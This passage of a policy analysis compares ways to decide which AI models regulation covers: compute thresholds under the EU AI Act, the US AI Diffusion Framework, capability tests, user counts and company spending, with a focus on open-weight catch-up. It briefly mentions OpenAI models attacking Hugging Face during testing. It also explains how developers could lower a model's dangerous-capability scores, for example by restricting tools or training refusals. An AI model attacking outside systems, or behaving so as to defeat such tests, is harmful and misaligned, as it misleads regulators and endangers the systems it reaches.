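A relative threshold would keep the number of newly covered models from growing each year. In the version that Kumar and Manning describe, the rules cover a model if its training compute is at least a tenth of that used for the largest model in existence at the start of the three-month period in which it was trained. Their median forecast is that about 60 new models would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, compared with about 142 that would cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could plan for roughly 15 new models a year, although the upper end of the forecast is about twice that.

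But a relative threshold corrects only for the growth of training runs, not for gains in efficiency, so it can rise even as other developers catch up with less compute. At the end of 2024, the largest model was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, which would have put the relative threshold at 5 × 10^24, half the European figure. DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, would have fallen below it by a factor of only 1.4. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch estimates took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. This would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25, leaving Kimi K2.5 below it by a factor of almost nine. Even Kimi K3 would probably fall below it, since Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 80 trillion tokens to reach that level.

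A wider band works better. Kumar and Manning also counted models within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest, or a factor of about 32, and got a median of 20 to 24 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would be above it if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Kimi K2.5, though Kimi K2.5 itself would still be below it. The regulator would have to deal with only six to eight more models a year.

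The threshold also raises practical problems because it depends on the compute of a single model. Outsiders may be able to estimate that compute only roughly, and one wasteful training run could exempt several better models from the rules. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend across frontier models instead, which would reduce these problems. They also warn that leading developers might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. For instance, a company that announced a run of 10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 10^26 and exempt its own smaller models.

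Developers also need to know the rules before they start training a model. Training takes two to six months, so if the threshold changes every three months, a run could begin below it and finish above it, or the reverse. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range they expect for future thresholds, so that companies can plan.

A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to get early warning from the developers who spend the most, but it is much less useful for finding the most capable open-weight models.

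### The EU's debate over 10^25

Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to update the threshold when this is necessary to reflect new technology or industry practice. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt by itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led the Commission to consider changing the threshold. In the spring, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that developers had probably trained large numbers of models with more compute than the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Regnier said the threshold should change over time, though he did not say whether it should go up or down. He also said the Commission should add benchmarks and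 other indicators of capability.

Out-Law saw a case for either raising or lowering the threshold. Raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, which followed criticism of EU technology rules by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and US Vice President JD Vance. The case for lowering it was DeepSeek's achievement, which others were likely to copy.

Most of the pressure was for a higher threshold. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It conceded that a compute threshold can miss large improvements made with little compute, but its proposed change to the threshold addressed only the opposite problem, catching too many models.

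The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice also thought the threshold covered too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that there might be hundreds of models above 10^25 within a few years. They wrote that the Commission could respond by updating the threshold, giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest it, using criteria other than compute, or announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

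A leading developer may release several models a year, so there could be hundreds of models without hundreds of companies. If 15 companies made the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, they would average about five each. They could reuse much of their paperwork, and the code doesn't require them to repeat risk assessments that are still appropriate. The Next Web counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, while the drafters wanted a safety unit of 100. With 36 people, the evaluation unit would still have more than two models to examine for every member of staff.

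France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, they hoped to reduce the burden on local companies. An obvious example is the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large 2 is, by Epoch's estimate, above the current threshold but far below 10^26. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider reform of digital rules.

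#### The case for 10^26

The most detailed proposal comes from a Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, which gives their own views and not the Commission's. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. At each review, the regulator would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast efficiency is rising. Erben and colleagues argue for a higher threshold partly because of the number of models, but also because the regulator can assess only so many properly and because a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it, for instance when defenders start using AI themselves.

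Elsewhere in the study, they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body to fixed review dates. Such a body could react faster to a breakthrough, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict. A minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies, would give companies some stability.

Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort, because it would bring many old models under the rules. Kumar and Manning's database supports this concern. In 2023, it had 4 models above 10^25 operations and 19 above 10^24, and it probably missed more of the smaller ones. For cheap models with frontier capabilities, Erben and colleagues would rely on other parts of the Act, such as the Commission's power to designate a model individually.

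A threshold of 10^26 would come close to their aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, at least for a while. But it would suit open-weight catch-up badly, because by Epoch's estimates it would exclude GPT-5 and every open-weight model whose compute is known. Kimi K3, which very probably crossed 10^25 only in July 2026, would leave the strictest class almost as soon as it had entered. If the Commission then kept raising the threshold in line with training runs, as the study suggests for current trends, the gap between the threshold and open-weight models would widen. A threshold of 10^26 in mid-2025 would have reached about 10^27 by the end of 2026, twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

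Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also has drawbacks, mainly for the developers of over-included models and the officials who handle them. However, over-inclusion is easier to correct than a missed model, because the developer has a strong incentive to file a rebuttal. Leaving the threshold where it is and speeding up rebuttals therefore seems a better way to catch open-weight models than raising it and relying on designation. This argument becomes less convincing if the number of models grows to 165 and the AI Office doesn't grow with it.

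So far, the Commission has in effect chosen to wait. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had called for one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The Digital Omnibus left Article 51 unchanged in July. As of December 2026, the threshold therefore still appears to be 10^25 FLOP, with no formal proposal to amend it.

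### A threshold that moved with open-weight models

The United States briefly had a rule that took open-weight progress into account. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Framework. The export rule was meant to keep advanced chips and models away from hostile countries. It also required a licence to send the parameters of a closed model abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. For most destinations, officials would deny the licence by default.

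The framework exempted open-weight models entirely because the Bureau knew of none above 10^26 and judged that the best ones were less powerful than the best closed models. The Bureau also thought that the benefits for small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the policy and stresses that the Bureau chose it deliberately, knowing what it meant for security.

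Companies could also train a published model further without needing a licence for the result. The allowance was at least 2 × 10^25 operations, over three times the total compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

A second exemption, for closed models that open-weight ones had overtaken, allowed the rule's effective threshold to move. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Its press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), explains that such closed models are not controlled even if their training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Each new open-weight record would therefore exempt some closed models from the controls.

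The legal text expresses this differently. It exempts a closed model if its training took fewer operations than the number "needed to train" a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold is

Threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C_open

where C_open is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. An exporter could work this out itself or ask the Bureau, with technical advice from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

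The press release compares models' capabilities, while the legal text compares their training compute. The two tests agree only if open-weight developers need about as much compute as closed ones to reach the same capabilities. The Bureau expected them to need more, because it believed secret methods let closed developers get better results from the same compute. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

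#### What happens when open models catch up

The three closed models that Epoch puts above 10^26 show how far apart the two tests are. By comparison of capabilities, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 would have been exempt from the day of their release, because DeepSeek-R1 already scored higher on Epoch's index. Grok 4 would have been controlled for about six months, until Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. (Some of these differences are small, and the officials might have chosen other benchmarks.)

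Comparing compute would have kept all three under control. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10^25 operations to train, so C_open stayed far below 10^26 and the threshold would not have moved. The law firm ArentFox Schiff seems to read the rule this way in *The Parting Blow*, where the figure is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. An exporter could argue instead that "needed" means needed with an American developer's own methods. That would give a much higher number, but officials would have to estimate it for each developer.

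So the compute version works only if open-weight developers catch up by using as much training compute as the leaders. If they catch up by training more efficiently, it behaves like an ordinary fixed threshold.

The capability version does respond to catch-up, but a short lag makes it very permissive. With a four-month lag, a closed model's parameters would be controlled before release and for about four months afterwards. AKE Group (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several combined benchmarks, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under this rule and that ranking, Anthropic could have exported Opus 4.8's parameters without a licence as soon as Moonshot published K3's. If an open-weight model ranked first, the rule would control no closed models.

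This mostly makes sense for preventing theft, because keeping a model secret does little good once a better one is public. Its weakness is that it relies on general benchmarks, which may not cover hacking. An open-weight model could overtake a closed one on average while the closed one remained better at attacking computer networks, so a hostile government would still have a reason to steal the closed model.

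The same idea would do more damage in a safety law such as the AI Act. A closed model with hundreds of millions of users can cause harm whether or not a better open-weight model exists, and its developer can still report incidents and fix faults. Exempting every closed model that an open-weight model has overtaken would remove the duties to do so from most of the market. Moonshot could also release its American competitors from their obligations by publishing a better open-weight model, and a developer of closed models could do the same for its own older models by publishing the weights of a slightly better one.

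Nobody had to apply the moving threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before then the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau also said it would issue a replacement.

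## What could replace or supplement training compute

Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a comparison of capabilities could release a closed model from control. Regulators could also use capabilities, number of users, or the size of the company behind a model to decide whether to cover it in the first place. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers who advise technology companies, list all three as possible criteria in *Beyond FLOPs*. They insist that any criterion must be clear, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applies to them.

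Three models help to compare the options. The first is Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that nearly matched GPT-5 and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The second is a hypothetical distilled model. A start-up trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, fine-tunes it on the answers of a leading closed model, and publishes the weights, using about 8 × 10^23 operations in total. Suppose it writes exploits almost as well as the closed model but has much less knowledge of everything else. The third is xAI's closed model Grok 3, which took 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train. If xAI still sold it at the end of 2026, it would be about 35 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

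A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would want to examine Kimi K2.5 and the distilled student, and to spend little time on Grok 3. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers Grok 3 but leaves out the other two.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is much closer to what regulators care about than a count of operations. But it is hard to turn many test results into a yes or a no. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) worked on a milder version of this problem for the Joint Research Centre in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They asked how to tell from a model's abilities whether it is general-purpose. They began with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from theories of human intelligence, and narrowed these to four domains to save developers work: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction,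 and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model gets a score in each domain, and a formula combines the four scores.

The choice of formula can decide the result. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, and the pass mark is 0.5:

Arithmetic mean: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.70

Geometric mean: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

Harmonic mean: 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30

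A model can count as general-purpose by the arithmetic and geometric means of its scores but not by the harmonic mean, so a developer could avoid rules that use the harmonic mean by making its model bad at one thing. Burden and colleagues compare the three formulas without recommending one. They also leave the pass mark to regulators, who would have to keep revising it.

An average score seems the wrong measure of systemic risk, because one dangerous ability is enough to create it. The distilled student would have a mediocre average but an excellent hacking score. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of this pattern. On a test of picking out objects in photographs, a specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while Google's more general PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A law about systemic risk would therefore need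 a separate threshold for each danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, and would have to cover any model that exceeded at least one. If those thresholds stayed fixed, more models would exceed them every year, as happens with a fixed compute threshold, but every model covered would have a dangerous ability.

Capability tests give less warning than compute. A developer can test versions of a model saved during training but can't get the final results until the model is finished. By then the developer has spent the money and wants to release the model.

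Test results are also easier to manipulate. A developer that tests its own model's hacking ability can lower the score by allowing few attempts, little inference compute or no software tools, or by training the model to refuse the test questions, without making the product worse for ordinary customers. A regulator would need its own testers, with access to a version that doesn't refuse, and questions that developers haven't seen. Outsiders can repeat the tests on an open-weight model after its release and expose a misleading result, but by then anyone can have a copy.

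Good tests would catch Kimi K2.5 and the student, provided that somebody ran them, and would clear Grok 3.

### How the US framework selects models

The United States already selects models by capability, but only by cyber capability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure, no mention of open or closed weights, and no provision for testing biological or chemical abilities.

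Developers of covered models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this provision to create a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July.

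The administration finished a more detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to people briefed on the text and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes its account of the exclusion to three people.

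The exclusion may have been temporary. On 4 August, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add them. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage among the things the public didn't know.

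Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same standard to every company. Officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (another *Scoop* from Axios, 2026).

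That may work for a handful of American companies that talk to the White House regularly, but it is little use for developers outside that circle, especially foreign ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

The framework also gives the government less notice than a compute threshold would. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the government gets about a month's notice. A developer that notifies the European Commission around the start of pre-training might give the Commission six months.

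Under the August text, all three example models would escape review. Kimi K2.5 and the distilled student are open-weight, and Grok 3 is no longer state-of-the-art. A regulator would want only Grok 3 to escape review.

### Designation by the European Commission

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

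Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its kinds of input and output, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its impact on the EU market, and its number of registered users. The Commission adds in its published answers on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model needs both to carry out a long cyberattack without help.

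Designation is hard to game because there is no fixed line to stay under. That flexibility also illustrates the problem Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn about, since a developer can't calculate in advance whether seven criteria will lead to designation. Occasionally designating an obviously powerful model would do little harm to predictability. Predictability would suffer more if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and then relied on designation for most open-weight models.

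The larger weakness is that officials may not learn of a model until it is released, because a developer that stays below 10^25 operations doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission could have designated Kimi K2.5 after its release, and Moonshot would then have had to evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but the weights would already have been public. The distilled student is even easier to overlook, because few people watch a small start-up and the model's general scores are unremarkable. Grok 3 doesn't need to be designated, because its compute already triggers the presumption.

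### Counting users

Some risks depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. A mediocre model with a bias against certain job applicants could do widespread damage if thousands of employers relied on it. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a way to bring such models under the AI Act. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Developers above a reporting threshold would disclose usage figures for their models, covering apps, websites and APIs (the connections that let other companies' software use a model). The regulator would then use these figures to calibrate a trigger.

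Annex XIII already has a cruder measure, the number of registered business users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 such users in the Union.

The developer of a closed model can take these numbers from its own records, and an auditor can check them. But they leave some room for manipulation, because one business account may serve thousands of people the developer never sees.

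Nobody has complete records of who uses an open-weight model. Moonshot can count the people who use Kimi K2.5 on its own service, but not those who run it elsewhere. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download could serve a hospital group with 50,000 employees, while a program that fetches the model every night could add 365 downloads a year without adding a user. A reach trigger would therefore undercount the users of both Kimi K2.5 and the distilled student.

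Reach also can't give advance warning, because a model has no public users before its release. It is a poor measure of the danger from hacking too, since one criminal group can do a lot of damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses. A reach trigger would cover Grok 3 if it had enough users, which would be reasonable for risks such as bias. The duties it imposes should then fit those risks, since testing an outdated model for frontier hacking skills would achieve little.

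### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that the law target large frontier AI companies rather than their individual models. The rules could apply to a company when its annual spending on AI research and development passed a certain amount. Its duties would concern how it operates, including how it protects its systems and what it does with models before release. California and New York partly take this approach by adding a revenue test to their compute thresholds.

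A regulator can know a company's spending before the company trains its next model, and accountants can check the figure. Spending also remains a meaningful measure when developers move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or find a more efficient way to train. A company might understate its spending by splitting itself up or booking research under another heading, though the law can counter splitting by adding up the spending of affiliates.

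These rules suit dangers that arise inside a company before release, such as the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. They can require a company to secure its test environments regardless of which model it is testing or how much compute was used to train it.

Spending is a poor way to identify developers who catch up cheaply. A threshold of one-tenth of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending would have excluded both MiniMax and Z.ai, although Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by only about five months. Revenue would probably be an even worse measure, because an open-weight developer gives away its main product.

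Whether a spending rule would cover Moonshot depends on where the threshold is set. At Heim and Koessler's price, the compute for Kimi K2.5's pre-training cost only about $4 million. The company's total research spending must have been far higher, but European or American officials would find it hard to audit a company in Beijing. The start-up behind the distilled student would almost certainly be exempt. xAI would be covered because of its size, but it would have little extra work to do for Grok 3 if the duties applied to the company as a whole.

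A distillation clause would target the student model more directly, covering it if its teacher exceeded the thresholds and the regulator could prove the link between them. New York removed such a clause from its RAISE Act, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to Arizona's HB 4098, a bill with the same combination of compute, cost and distillation criteria.

Some states regulate uses instead. Colorado's SB24-205, for example, defines a high-risk system as one that plays a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or health care. Regulating uses avoids the need to rank models, and it can apply to a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It does little about hacking, because hackers are already breaking the law.

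### The three models under each criterion

| Criterion | When a regulator can usually know | Kimi K2.5 | Distilled student | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Separate capability tests for each danger | End of training | Caught if tested | Caught if tested | Cleared |
| Commission designation | Often only after release | Possible | Possible but unlikely | Unnecessary |
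| Number of users | After release | Undercounted | Undercounted | Caught if popular |
| Company's research spending | Before training | Depends on the line | Missed | Company covered |
| US framework, August 2026 text | Up to about a month before release | Excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, then tests | Before training, with results at the end | Missed | Missed | Flagged, then cleared |
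| Compute above 10^24 FLOP, then tests | Before training, with results at the end | Flagged, then caught | Missed | Flagged, then cleared |

Only capability tests classify all three models correctly. But someone has to know that a model exists and test it in time, which is why many proposals also use training compute.

### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to flag a model early and test results to decide which duties apply. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, similarly suggests that officials under the American framework could keep their dangerous-capability tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

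This design would improve on the AI Act for models that a compute threshold covers unnecessarily, such as Grok 3. Under the Act, the strict duties apply until the developer successfully argues that its model should be exempt.

It does much less about missed models, because the tests reach only the models that the screen has flagged. Roughly,

Share of dangerous models covered = share flagged × share of those that the tests identify

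If the screen flags 60% of the dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of those, the rules cover 54%. Perfect tests would raise this only to 60%.

It therefore makes sense to set the screen low and attach only light duties to it, such as notification and a standard set of tests. At 10^24 operations, it would flag DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and the other leading open-weight models whose compute Epoch has estimated. It would also cover more models than a higher threshold, but probably a manageable number. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models above a threshold grows about two years later when the threshold is ten times higher. If the same lag applies between 10^24 and 10^25, about 165 models would be above 10^24 at the end of 2026, nearly 50 of them new that year. If two people spent two weeks testing each new model, testing would take four or five full-time staff. The real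 number of models could easily be higher, because databases miss many smaller ones.

However, a screen at 10^24 operations would soon miss models as capable as Kimi K2.5. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers could build such a model with less compute than that by about September 2027. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's essay gives as most likely, they could do so by about November 2026.

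Ordinary benchmarks could provide a second screen that doesn't depend on compute. A regulator might require developers to give notice before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a certain level. Developers usually run these benchmarks before a release anyway, and because they want high scores for advertising, they have less reason to hide a good result in programming than in hacking. This screen would flag Kimi K2.5 and its successors. It could still miss the distilled student, whose general scores are mediocre, unless the regulator also required a hacking test, which a start-up might prefer not to run.

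### Why open-weight models need tests before release

Suppose testers start on the day a model comes out and discover after 30 days that it can break into hospital networks. The developer of a closed model can restrict it at once, though the public has already had the dangerous version for a month. If the weights are public, it is too late to withdraw the copies. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

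The result would still help defenders, though an earlier closed model should already have given them most of that warning.

Governments can also pressure companies that host or use the model. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed using the Entity List, which places special trade restrictions on foreign organisations. Such measures might reduce lawful use, but a criminal group with its own hardware could ignore them.

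Tests before an open-weight release must be more demanding than tests of a closed model because they have to cover what other people may do with the weights for years. The developer of a closed model controls its tools and inference compute, and can test it again when either changes. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, train it further on hacking problems and connect it to tools that don't exist yet. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, researchers have already shown that open-weight systems can reproduce the kind of reasoning about software flaws that made Mythos notable. Testers should therefore try such modifications themselves and leave a safety margin, since later improvements may push a model that was just below the capability limit at release above it within a year.

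Some developers do little of this work voluntarily. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety report before release only for systemic-risk models, so a developer can publish the weights of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations before any official has tested it. To close that gap, the duty to test would have to start when a developer plans to publish a capable model's weights, whatever its training compute.
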